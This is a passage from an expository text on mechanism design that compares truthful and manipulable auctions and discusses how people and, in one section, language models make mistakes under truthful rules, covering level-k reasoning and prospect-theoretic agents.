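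*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that requiring truthfulness does not lower the welfare that can be guaranteed at two extremes. If values are simple enough, the designer can find the best allocation and use Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. If values can take any form, even non-truthful algorithms guarantee only about 1/√*m* of the optimum, and truthful mechanisms can match this if they may randomise. Between these extremes, researchers have proved several gaps between what truthful mechanisms and non-truthful algorithms can guarantee.

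| Result | Bidders' values | What is limited | Ordinary algorithm | Truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Submodular | Questions about the value of a bundle | 0.63 | At most 1/*m*<sup>*γ*</sup> for some fixed *γ* > 0 |
| 2012 | Submodular, with short descriptions | Computing time | 0.63 | Roughly 1/√*m* at most, without randomisation |
| 2020 | XOS, two bidders | Communication | 0.75 | About 0.746 at most, without randomisation |
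| 2024 | Subadditive or single-minded, three bidders | Communication | 0.5 | About 0.366 at most, without randomisation |

The 2011 result, from Dughmi and Vondrák's *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions*, covers even mechanisms that are *truthful in expectation*, meaning that honesty is best on average over the mechanism's coin tosses. The gap was surprising because an earlier mechanism of this kind had matched the ordinary algorithm's 0.63 for a large subclass of submodular values.

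In *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012) found a gap even when bidders submit a short description of all their values. This answers the objection that the 2011 gap arises only because the designer must learn one bundle's value at a time, which is slow. Their result assumes that no fast randomised method can solve every NP-complete problem.

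Dobzinski and Vondrák's proof uses the fact that in every truthful mechanism, the other bidders' reports determine a menu of bundles and prices for Ana. The mechanism must give her the choice she likes best, or she would lie to get it. They show that a mechanism with a good guarantee must sometimes offer a bidder an exponentially long menu, and they construct values for which finding the best choice on that menu means solving a hard logic puzzle. An algorithm that doesn't have to be truthful can avoid the puzzle by giving Ana a good bundle instead of the best one.

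The 2020 result, from Assadi and colleagues, was the first proven gap in communication, but it is a gap of only 1/240. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, proved the first for more than two bidders, and their figure of 0.366 has a simple explanation. Suppose Cleo wants only one bundle, and Ana and Ben have subadditive values. The most that Ana and Ben could get from all the items is *c*. The mechanism offers Cleo her bundle at a price of *xc*, and two things can go wrong:

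- Cleo values the bundle at slightly more than *xc* and buys it, but the remaining items are worth almost nothing to Ana and Ben. Welfare is about *xc*, although it could have been *c*.
- Cleo values the bundle at slightly less than *xc* and does not buy it, but Ana and Ben could have got *c* from the remaining items alone. Optimal welfare is about *c* + *xc*. With limited communication, the designer can guarantee only *c*/2 from Ana and Ben.

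The mechanism therefore guarantees at most the smaller of *x* and 1/(2 + 2*x*). Raising the price increases the first and lowers the second, so the best price makes them equal. This gives 2*x*² + 2*x* = 1, so *x* = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The full proof shows that, with limited communication, the designer cannot tell which of the two cases she faces.

The gaps may be much larger with many bidders. Ron and colleagues report that when all bidders have submodular, XOS or subadditive values, the best known truthful mechanisms without randomisation guarantee only about √(ln *m*/*m*) of the optimal welfare for *m* items. That is roughly 3 per cent for 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, while ordinary algorithms guarantee at least half. But as of 2024 nobody had proved that truthful mechanisms must do so badly when only communication is limited. Randomised truthful mechanisms do much better,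 with a guarantee that shrinks extremely slowly as the number of items grows.

None of these results shows a manipulable mechanism achieving higher welfare than a truthful one in equilibrium, because the ordinary algorithms assume honest input. For two XOS bidders, the algorithm achieves 0.75 if both answer its questions truthfully, but they may have good reason not to, so it may fall short of 0.75 when they act in their own interest.

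### Selling every item separately

To compare mechanisms fairly, we need a manipulable one whose welfare we can bound in equilibrium. One example is the *simultaneous item auction*, in which the designer auctions all the items separately but at the same time. The designer has almost nothing to compute, and bidders submit one number per item. Bidders cannot express how the value of one item depends on getting another, so they have to bid strategically.

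We can prove a guarantee for first-price auctions in a few lines if each bidder wants only one item and the bidders know one another's values. Suppose the best allocation would give Ana an item that she values at *v*, and the winning bid for that item in equilibrium is *p*. She could bid *v*/2 on it and nothing on the others. If *p* is below *v*/2, she would win and gain *v*/2. Otherwise she might win nothing, but *v*/2 − *p* is then zero or negative. In both cases this bid gives her at least *v*/2 − *p*, so her equilibrium utility is at least that much.

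Adding this up over all bidders shows that their total utility is at least half the optimal welfare, minus the total of the winning bids. Welfare is the bidders' utility plus the seller's revenue, so every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) raises this to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, by using a better alternative bid. The bound holds even when bidders do not know one another's values, provided the values are independent. Syrgkanis and Tardos's *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) generalizes the argument to *smooth* mechanisms, in which each player has an alternative strategy that guarantees her enough utility, as Ana's bid of *v*/2 does. Running several smooth mechanisms together produces another smooth mechanism, so a guarantee for one auction can carry over to many. If the designer sells the items one after another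 to bidders who each want one, the guarantee from the simple proof falls from one half to one quarter.

*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) extended the guarantees to all subadditive values. If values are independent across bidders, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the optimum with first-price auctions, and at least a quarter with second-price auctions as long as bidders do not bid more than their values. Ana does not know which items she would get in the best allocation, so in the proof she draws imaginary rivals from the prior, works out which items she would get against them, and bids for those.

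These guarantees fail when bidders need items in combination. A bidder who wants all the items or none risks paying for a subset that is useless to her, so she may bid very little. Equilibrium welfare can then fall to around 1/√*m* of the optimum. The second-price guarantee also fails if bidders' values are correlated.

### Does the simple auction beat truthful mechanisms?

Manipulable mechanisms appear to achieve higher welfare than truthful ones for the submodular bidders in Dobzinski and Vondrák's result. With 10,000 items and limited computing time, a truthful mechanism without randomisation can guarantee only about 1 per cent of the optimum, ignoring constant factors. Every equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions achieves at least 50 per cent of the optimum. This comparison allows for strategic bidding, unlike those with ordinary algorithms.

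But the auction leaves the hard computation to the bidders. Dobzinski and Vondrák note that, with the values they construct, even finding the bundle a bidder would buy at given prices is NP-hard. Bidders who cannot do that are unlikely to find their equilibrium bids. If they can, a randomised truthful mechanism can use their answers to the same question to achieve far more than 1 per cent.

The limits on communication do not prove that the simple auction achieves higher welfare than truthful mechanisms either. For two XOS bidders, its guarantee is below the 0.746 limit on truthful mechanisms. The three-bidder result includes a single-minded bidder, who needs items in combination, so the simple auction's guarantee does not apply.

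Equilibria can be hard to find in simple auctions too. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (2023) cites a 2014 result by Cai and Papadimitriou that finding an exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium in auctions of many items can be PP-hard, which experts believe is harder than NP-complete. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) adds that even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard to find in simultaneous second-price auctions. According to *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), researchers know little about how hard the problem is in other auctions of many items.

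If the designer cannot calculate the equilibrium, she cannot run the truthful counterpart, so the revelation principle gives her no practical way to match the auction. But if she cannot calculate it even with every bidder's value, the bidders may not reach it either, and a guarantee about equilibrium welfare may then not apply to the actual outcome.

Defenders of simple auctions reply that the guarantee holds under a much weaker condition than equilibrium. The proof for first-price auctions uses only that Ana does at least as well as she would by bidding *v*/2 on one item. If the same bidders meet repeatedly and each learns to do at least that well on average, average welfare is still at least half the optimum. *Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (2015) makes this point for XOS values. Bidders only have to do as well as they would with a few bids that they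 can read off their own price lists, whereas learning to do as well as the best of all possible combinations of bids is hard.

The reply is weaker for subadditive values in general. Feldman and colleagues explain that there is then no natural bid for a given bundle, and that the bids in their proof depend heavily on how the other bidders behave. A bidder would need to know a good deal about her rivals to use these bids.

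## Checking whether players find their best strategies

The proof of the revelation principle assumes that players have already found their best strategies. If they make mistakes, a manipulable mechanism and its truthful counterpart can produce different outcomes. For example, average welfare in the first-price auction fell from 2/3 to 5/8 when only one bidder shaded his bid. In the truthful counterpart, the other bidder would only have had to report his value.

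Mistakes can also raise welfare. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example of choosing a group of strangers, the manipulable mechanism beat the best truthful one whenever Ana failed to find a profitable lie. So whether mistakes favour a manipulable mechanism depends on which ones the players make and how well they would play under truthful rules.

### Can every mistake help?

Othman and Sandholm (2008), in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, looked for mechanisms that gain from any mistake, so that the designer need not predict which ones players will make. They call a mechanism *manipulation-optimal* if it meets two conditions:

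- If all players use their best strategies, welfare is the same as under a truthful mechanism that no other truthful mechanism improves on.
- If any player misses her best strategy, welfare is strictly higher.

They assume that a player who does best by being honest will be honest. Only *manipulable types*, those that do better by lying, make mistakes.

No mechanism can meet the second condition if some player has two manipulable types whose best lies lead to different outcomes. To see why, suppose Ana has two such types and the other players' types and reports are fixed. She does best by sending message *m* if she has the first type and *n* if she has the second.

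1. If the first type sends *n* by mistake, welfare must rise. Ana is no better off, because *m* was her best message, so the others must be better off with *n* than with *m*.
2. If the second type sends *m* by mistake, welfare must rise again. By the same reasoning, the others must be better off with *m* than with *n*.

These two requirements contradict each other. Most familiar manipulable mechanisms fail for this reason, since nearly every type has its own best lie. In the double auction, for example, a buyer who mistakenly bids too high may raise welfare, but one who bids too low hurts both herself and the seller. Conitzer and Sandholm's mechanism avoids this problem because Ana gains by lying only when she has no favourite group.

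Othman and Sandholm give a two-player example that meets both conditions. Ana and Ben each have a low or a high type, and their reports lead to one of four outcomes.

| Ana reports | Ben reports | Outcome | Ana's utility if low | Ana's utility if high | Ben's utility if low | Ben's utility if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | W | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| High | Low | X | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
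| Low | High | Y | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Low | Low | Z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting "high" is a dominant strategy for every type. For example, if Ana's type is low, reporting "high" gets her 1 instead of 0 when Ben reports "high", and 4 instead of 3 when he reports "low". If both players find their best strategies, the outcome is always W. Total welfare depends on their true types as follows.

| True types | W | X | Y | Z |
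|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana low, Ben high | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Ana high, Ben low | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both high | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose a low player reports honestly by mistake. If both players are low, the outcome is X, Y or Z, and each gives higher welfare than the 2 from W. If only Ana is low, her mistake leads to Y and raises welfare from 5 to 6. If only Ben is low, his mistake leads to X and raises welfare from 4 to 5.

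Without lotteries, no truthful mechanism improves on always choosing W. A better mechanism would still have to choose W when both players are high, because every other outcome is worse in that case. If only Ana is low, Y would be better than W, but she gets 0 from Y and could get 1 from W by claiming to be high. Likewise, if only Ben is low, X would be better than W, but he would claim to be high to get W. If both are low, each of X, Y and Z gives one of them 0, and that player would claim to be high to get W.

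The example fails if the designer can use lotteries. Suppose she tosses a coin between X and Y when both players report "low", and chooses W otherwise. A low Ana then expects 2 from reporting honestly and a low Ben expects 1.5, while either would get 1 by claiming to be high. High players also do best by reporting honestly. When both players are low, welfare is now 3.5, compared with 2 if they play the manipulable mechanism well and 3 or 4 if they play it badly.

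Ana and Ben also have different payoffs in this example. If players are interchangeable and the rule ignores who sent which report, no mechanism with dominant strategies is manipulation-optimal for social welfare. Suppose low players do best by reporting "high", but welfare would rise if they all mistakenly reported "low". They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would be better off if everyone reported "low" than if everyone reported "high", but each still gains by reporting "high".

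A designer can use this to build a better truthful mechanism. If high players also prefer the "low" outcome, she always chooses it. Otherwise she chooses it only when everyone reports "low", which makes honesty a dominant strategy. Either way, the truthful counterpart of the manipulable mechanism is not the best truthful mechanism, so the first condition fails.

### People misreport under truthful rules too

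Othman and Sandholm assume that players are honest whenever honesty is best for them, but real players often are not. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and colleagues told each bidder what a virtual prize was worth to her in dollars. They paid the winner that value minus the price, so they could see whether people bid honestly. They randomly assigned bidders to second-price or ascending auctions, and each person played 30 rounds with new values each time.

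Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in both ascending and second-price auctions, so the price should always equal the second-highest value. It did in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 per cent of the second-price auctions. Prices in the second-price auctions were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds, and several later experiments found the same difference between the two formats.

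Mistakes also occur when the stakes are high. The programme that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs uses a version of deferred acceptance, and only about one applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting. The programme advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order, yet 17 per cent of those surveyed said they had not done so. In an experiment that paid recent applicants according to their results under the same algorithm, 23 per cent submitted a false ranking. In Israel and Hungary, some university applicants ranked a degree without a scholarship above the same degree with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

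Truthful rules therefore do not guarantee honest reports. If Ana bids half her value in a second-price auction while Ben bids his full value, the item goes to the same person as in a first-price auction with those bids, and average welfare is again 5/8. A fair comparison has to allow for mistakes in both mechanisms.

Some people misreport because they do not believe the designer, and they may have good reason. Li notes that the medical matching programme once told applicants that honesty was in their interest, although its algorithm did not ensure this. Google made a similar error about its early advertising auctions.

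### Making honesty obvious

The second-price auction is the truthful counterpart of the ascending auction. Each bidder reports her value, and the outcome is the same as if every bidder had bid up to her reported value in an ascending auction. Honesty is the best strategy in both formats, but the reason is harder to see in the second-price auction.

Suppose Ana values an item at 0.8 and the price in an ascending auction has reached 0.6. If she leaves, she gets 0. If she stays until the price reaches 0.8, she either loses and gets 0 or wins and gains something, so she can decide to stay without thinking about Ben. In a second-price auction, she can rule out a bid of 0.9 only by working through Ben's possible bids.

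Li defines this difference precisely. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where another strategy first departs from it, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other strategy's best possible result. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant. The ascending auction meets this definition, but the second-price auction does not, because an honest bid might win nothing while a higher bid might win at a price below the bidder's value.

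An American spectrum auction completed in 2017 used this idea to buy broadcasting rights from television stations. The government made each station an offer that fell over time, and a station could leave the auction at any point and stay on the air. To decide which offers to lower, the auction used algorithms that checked up to 2.7 million possible interference constraints. Most stations could not have verified these calculations, but they did not need to verify them to see that they should leave once their offer fell below the value of staying on the air.

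Requiring obvious strategy-proofness limits which mechanisms a designer can use. The ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof auction that always gives the item to the person who values it most and charges only the winner. Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only under special patterns of school priorities.

### Language models in the same mechanisms

Language models also make mistakes in truthful mechanisms, and simpler formats help them too. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, tested four older models in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49, and in deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. The schools' priorities allowed an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks a student whether a certain school is her favourite among those remaining. If she says yes, she gets it at once, and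 if she says no, it stays available to her.

| Model | Average bid minus value, second-price | Average bid minus value, ascending | Pairs of schools in the wrong order, full ranking | Errors, step-by-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.4 | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 3% | 0% |

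The models tended to bid too little in second-price auctions, whereas people usually bid too much. Some of the models' bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value, but these large errors disappeared in the ascending format.

Changing only the instructions also had a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a rejection redirects a student without eliminating her, the average error in full rankings fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Asking the models to consider what others expected them to do instead raised the ranking error to 9.1 per cent and the average underbid in second-price auctions from $2.67 to $3.47. These models seem to have made mistakes because they looked for a strategy when they didn't need one.

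Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out the strongest reasoning models and expect them to master these auctions soon. The results are therefore poor evidence of how current models bid. It is also unclear whether better instructions would help people as much. They cite an experiment in which a new explanation of deferred acceptance improved people's understanding significantly but changed their behaviour only modestly.

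### When a confusing mechanism does better

Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, show that a designer who doubts that players will find their best strategies can be too cautious if she uses only mechanisms in which the best strategy is obvious. They call a mechanism *simple* if every type can recognise a best strategy, given the players' level of sophistication, and *complex* otherwise. In a complex mechanism, players avoid the strategies they can recognise as bad but may choose any of the others.

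In the main example, a platform wants to earn as much as possible from two traders, each of whom can buy or sell one unit of an asset. Ana values it at 0 or 2/3, and Ben values it at 1/3 or 1. Both values are low with probability 2/5, both are high with probability 2/5, and each mixed case has probability 1/10. The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism makes two offers, and whoever buys also pays the platform 1/3.

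1. Ana can sell to Ben at a price of 0.
2. If she refuses, Ben can sell to Ana at a price of 1/3.

Each trader sells if their value is low. If both values are high, there is no trade, so the platform earns 1/3 with probability 3/5, or 1/5 on average.

Suppose the platform adds a third offer, which lets Ana sell to Ben at 2/3 if he also refuses. The traders now always trade, and the platform always earns 1/3, whatever Ana decides. But if Ana's value is 0, she no longer has an obvious choice at the start. Selling at once gives her 0. Refusing gains her 2/3 if Ben also refuses, but if he sells to her, she pays 2/3 for something worthless to her.

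This guarantee covers profit but not social welfare. Average welfare, meaning the traders' gains plus the platform's profit, is about 0.27 with two offers. With three offers, it is 0.4 if Ana sells at once when her value is low, but only 0.13 if she always refuses, because the asset then often moves from Ben, who values it at 1/3, to Ana, who values it at 0. If she knew the probabilities, she would sell at once, because when her value is low, Ben's is also low four times out of five.

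Li and Dworczak attribute such gains to dropping the requirement that every type have a clear best strategy. Meeting that requirement for a few types can rule out good outcomes for everyone else, so a designer may do better by leaving those types confused. They mention voting as one such case, and a small election shows that social welfare can rise too.

Suppose three voters choose between A, B and C, which lie on a line in that order. Each voter gets 1 from her first choice, 1/2 from her second and 0 from her third. One voter in a thousand ranks B last, and the rest are equally likely to have each of the four single-peaked rankings. Since every ranking is possible, the best strategy-proof rule is a majority vote between B and one of the others, with an average total welfare of about 2.32. Electing the middle voter's favourite gives about 2.39. A voter who ranks B last may not know what to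 report under this rule, but such voters are too rare to lower the average by more than 0.01.

Dominant strategies face an even harsher limit when bidders are unsure of their own values. *Knightian Auctions* proves that no dominant-strategy mechanism can then guarantee much more welfare than giving the item to a random bidder. It also calculates how much welfare a designer can guarantee if bidders merely avoid dominated strategies.

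These results are compatible with Othman and Sandholm's because they make different comparisons. A manipulation-optimal mechanism must match the best truthful mechanism under perfect play and gain from every mistake. Li and Dworczak compare a complex mechanism with the best simple one, which may perform well below what sophisticated players could achieve. The complex mechanism has to stay above this lower benchmark, but mistakes don't have to improve the outcome. For example, if Ana has a low value and refuses the platform's first offer, profit stays the same and welfare falls.

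Li and Dworczak prove that, in a single-item auction, no complex mechanism guarantees the designer a higher expected payoff than the best obviously strategy-proof auction. She may still earn more in some cases when bidders are confused. For example, if an ascending auction lets bidders jump to a higher price, revenue never falls and may rise when somebody jumps unnecessarily. The extra revenue comes from the winning bidder, so it does not raise social welfare.

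### Traders who misjudge each other

A designer who can predict mistakes may be able to exploit them. In a *level-k* model, level-1 players expect others to choose at random, level-2 players expect others to be level 1, and so on. Each player chooses the best strategy given her belief. Experiments suggest that most people new to a game reason at the lowest two or three levels.

Crawford (2015) explains in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that the revelation principle does not hold for such players. Replacing a mechanism with its truthful counterpart changes the available messages, and so changes what level-1 players think random behaviour looks like. This can make their beliefs more or less accurate.

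In the split-the-difference double auction, for example, if Ana expects Ben's asking price to be spread evenly above a lowest price *L*, her best bid is 2*v*/3 + *L*/3. At level 1, she expects any price from 0 to 1, so *L* = 0 and she bids 2*v*/3. Ben reasons similarly and asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/3. At level 2, Ana expects Ben to ask for at least 1/3, so she bids 2*v*/3 + 1/9, and Ben asks for 2*c*/3 + 2/9.

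Suppose Ana's value is 0.6 and Ben's cost is 0.4. At level 1, she bids 0.4 and he asks for 0.6, so they do not trade. They also do not trade in equilibrium. At level 2, she bids about 0.51 and he asks for about 0.49, so they trade. Level 2 players expect the other side to bargain harder than it really does, so both make more generous offers.

| Traders | Expected gain, double auction | Expected gain, truthful counterpart |
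|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| In equilibrium | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Both level 2 | ≈ 0.153 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |

The level-2 figure rests on Crawford's assumption that traders who see no chance of trading offer their true value. The truthful counterpart gives the same result at every level because values are uniform. A level-1 trader expects random reports between 0 and 1, which have the same distribution as honest reports, so honesty is best for her. Higher-level traders then expect honesty, so it is best for them too.

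With level-2 traders, the gain from the manipulable double auction exceeds 9/64, the most that any mechanism can reach in equilibrium without a subsidy. With level-1 traders, it falls about two-fifths short of that amount. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of trader she faces. Crawford proves that if she doesn't know, and honesty must be best at every level, she can use only posted prices. The best posted price gains 1/8, which is less than the double auction gains with level-2 traders but more than it gains with level-1 traders.

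A mechanism built for level-k players can do better still. *Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) considers a seller whose cost is 2 or 6 and a buyer whose value is 3 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. They should trade unless the cost is 6 and the value is 3.

If both traders can refuse to trade, no truthful mechanism achieves the first best in Bayes-Nash equilibrium without a subsidy. The best prices for keeping them honest are 3 when the value and cost are both low and 6 when both are high. Let *p* be the price when the value is 7 and the cost is 2. The high-value buyer will be honest only if *p* is at most 4, because she could claim a value of 3 and sometimes pay only 3. The low-cost seller will be honest only if *p* is at least 5, because he could claim a cost of 6 and sometimes receive 6. No price meets both conditions. Without a subsidy, the traders can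 gain at most about 1.67 on average from a truthful mechanism, compared with 1.75 in the first best.

Kneeland's mechanism reaches 1.75 by letting traders with the same value or cost send different messages according to their level. When the value is 7 and the cost is 2, the prices are:

| | Level-1 seller | Level-2 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 buyer | 4.5 | 6 |
| Level-2 buyer | 3 | 4.5 |

A level-2 buyer expects to meet a level-1 seller and pay 3, and a level-2 seller expects to meet a level-1 buyer and receive 6. These prices are good enough that both reveal they want to trade. When they meet each other, they trade at 4.5, so the designer never has to cover the difference between the two expected prices. Each side also has an extra message that nobody sends. It affects only level-1 players, because they think others choose among all the messages at random.

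Kneeland shows that a designer can make such mechanisms work for a wide range of beliefs about the other trader's value or level. But the mechanisms depend on mistaken beliefs, and traders who use a mechanism repeatedly may learn that the promised prices are rarer than they thought. The approach offers no advantage if the designer must choose one price for each combination of value and cost, regardless of the traders' levels.

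### Players who do not maximise expected utility

The revelation principle can also fail for players who choose exactly what they prefer. When players randomise, the standard proof relies on an even chance of two equally good lotteries being as good as either one. This is true for anyone who maximises expected utility, but not always under *cumulative prospect theory*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model in which people give too much or too little weight to some probabilities.

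*Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) gives a numerical example of the difference. One player values an even chance of 4.60 or 0 at 2, and she values an even chance of 3.30 or 1 at 2 as well. But if a coin toss decides which of these lotteries she gets, each of the four prizes has a probability of 1/4, and she values the combined lottery at only 1.985. She would therefore rather have 1.99 for certain than the coin toss, although she prefers either lottery on its own to 1.99.

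Suppose a mechanism lets her choose between the two lotteries, and she decides by tossing a coin. She knows which lottery she has chosen when she sends her message, so that lottery is worth 2 to her. In the truthful counterpart, the designer tosses the coin after she reports her type. She then faces the combined lottery, and she will lie if a false report gets her 1.99 for certain.

Phade and Anantharam construct a two-player example in which this happens. In the original mechanism, a player with moderate preferences has two equally good messages, each worth about 5.824 to her, and she picks one at random. In the counterpart, an honest report is worth only about 5.699 to her, while pretending to be another type gives her 5.816 for certain. If the designer changes only the outcome for two players with moderate preferences, she cannot raise the value of an honest report above 5.80.

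The designer can solve this by tossing the coins earlier. She tosses one for each player, tells that player the result in private, and then asks for the player's type. Each player now faces the same lottery as in the original mechanism, and honesty is an equilibrium again. Phade and Anantharam prove that private messages of this kind restore the revelation principle for Bayes-Nash equilibrium, so players don't need to lie about their types if they know the result of the coin toss before they report.
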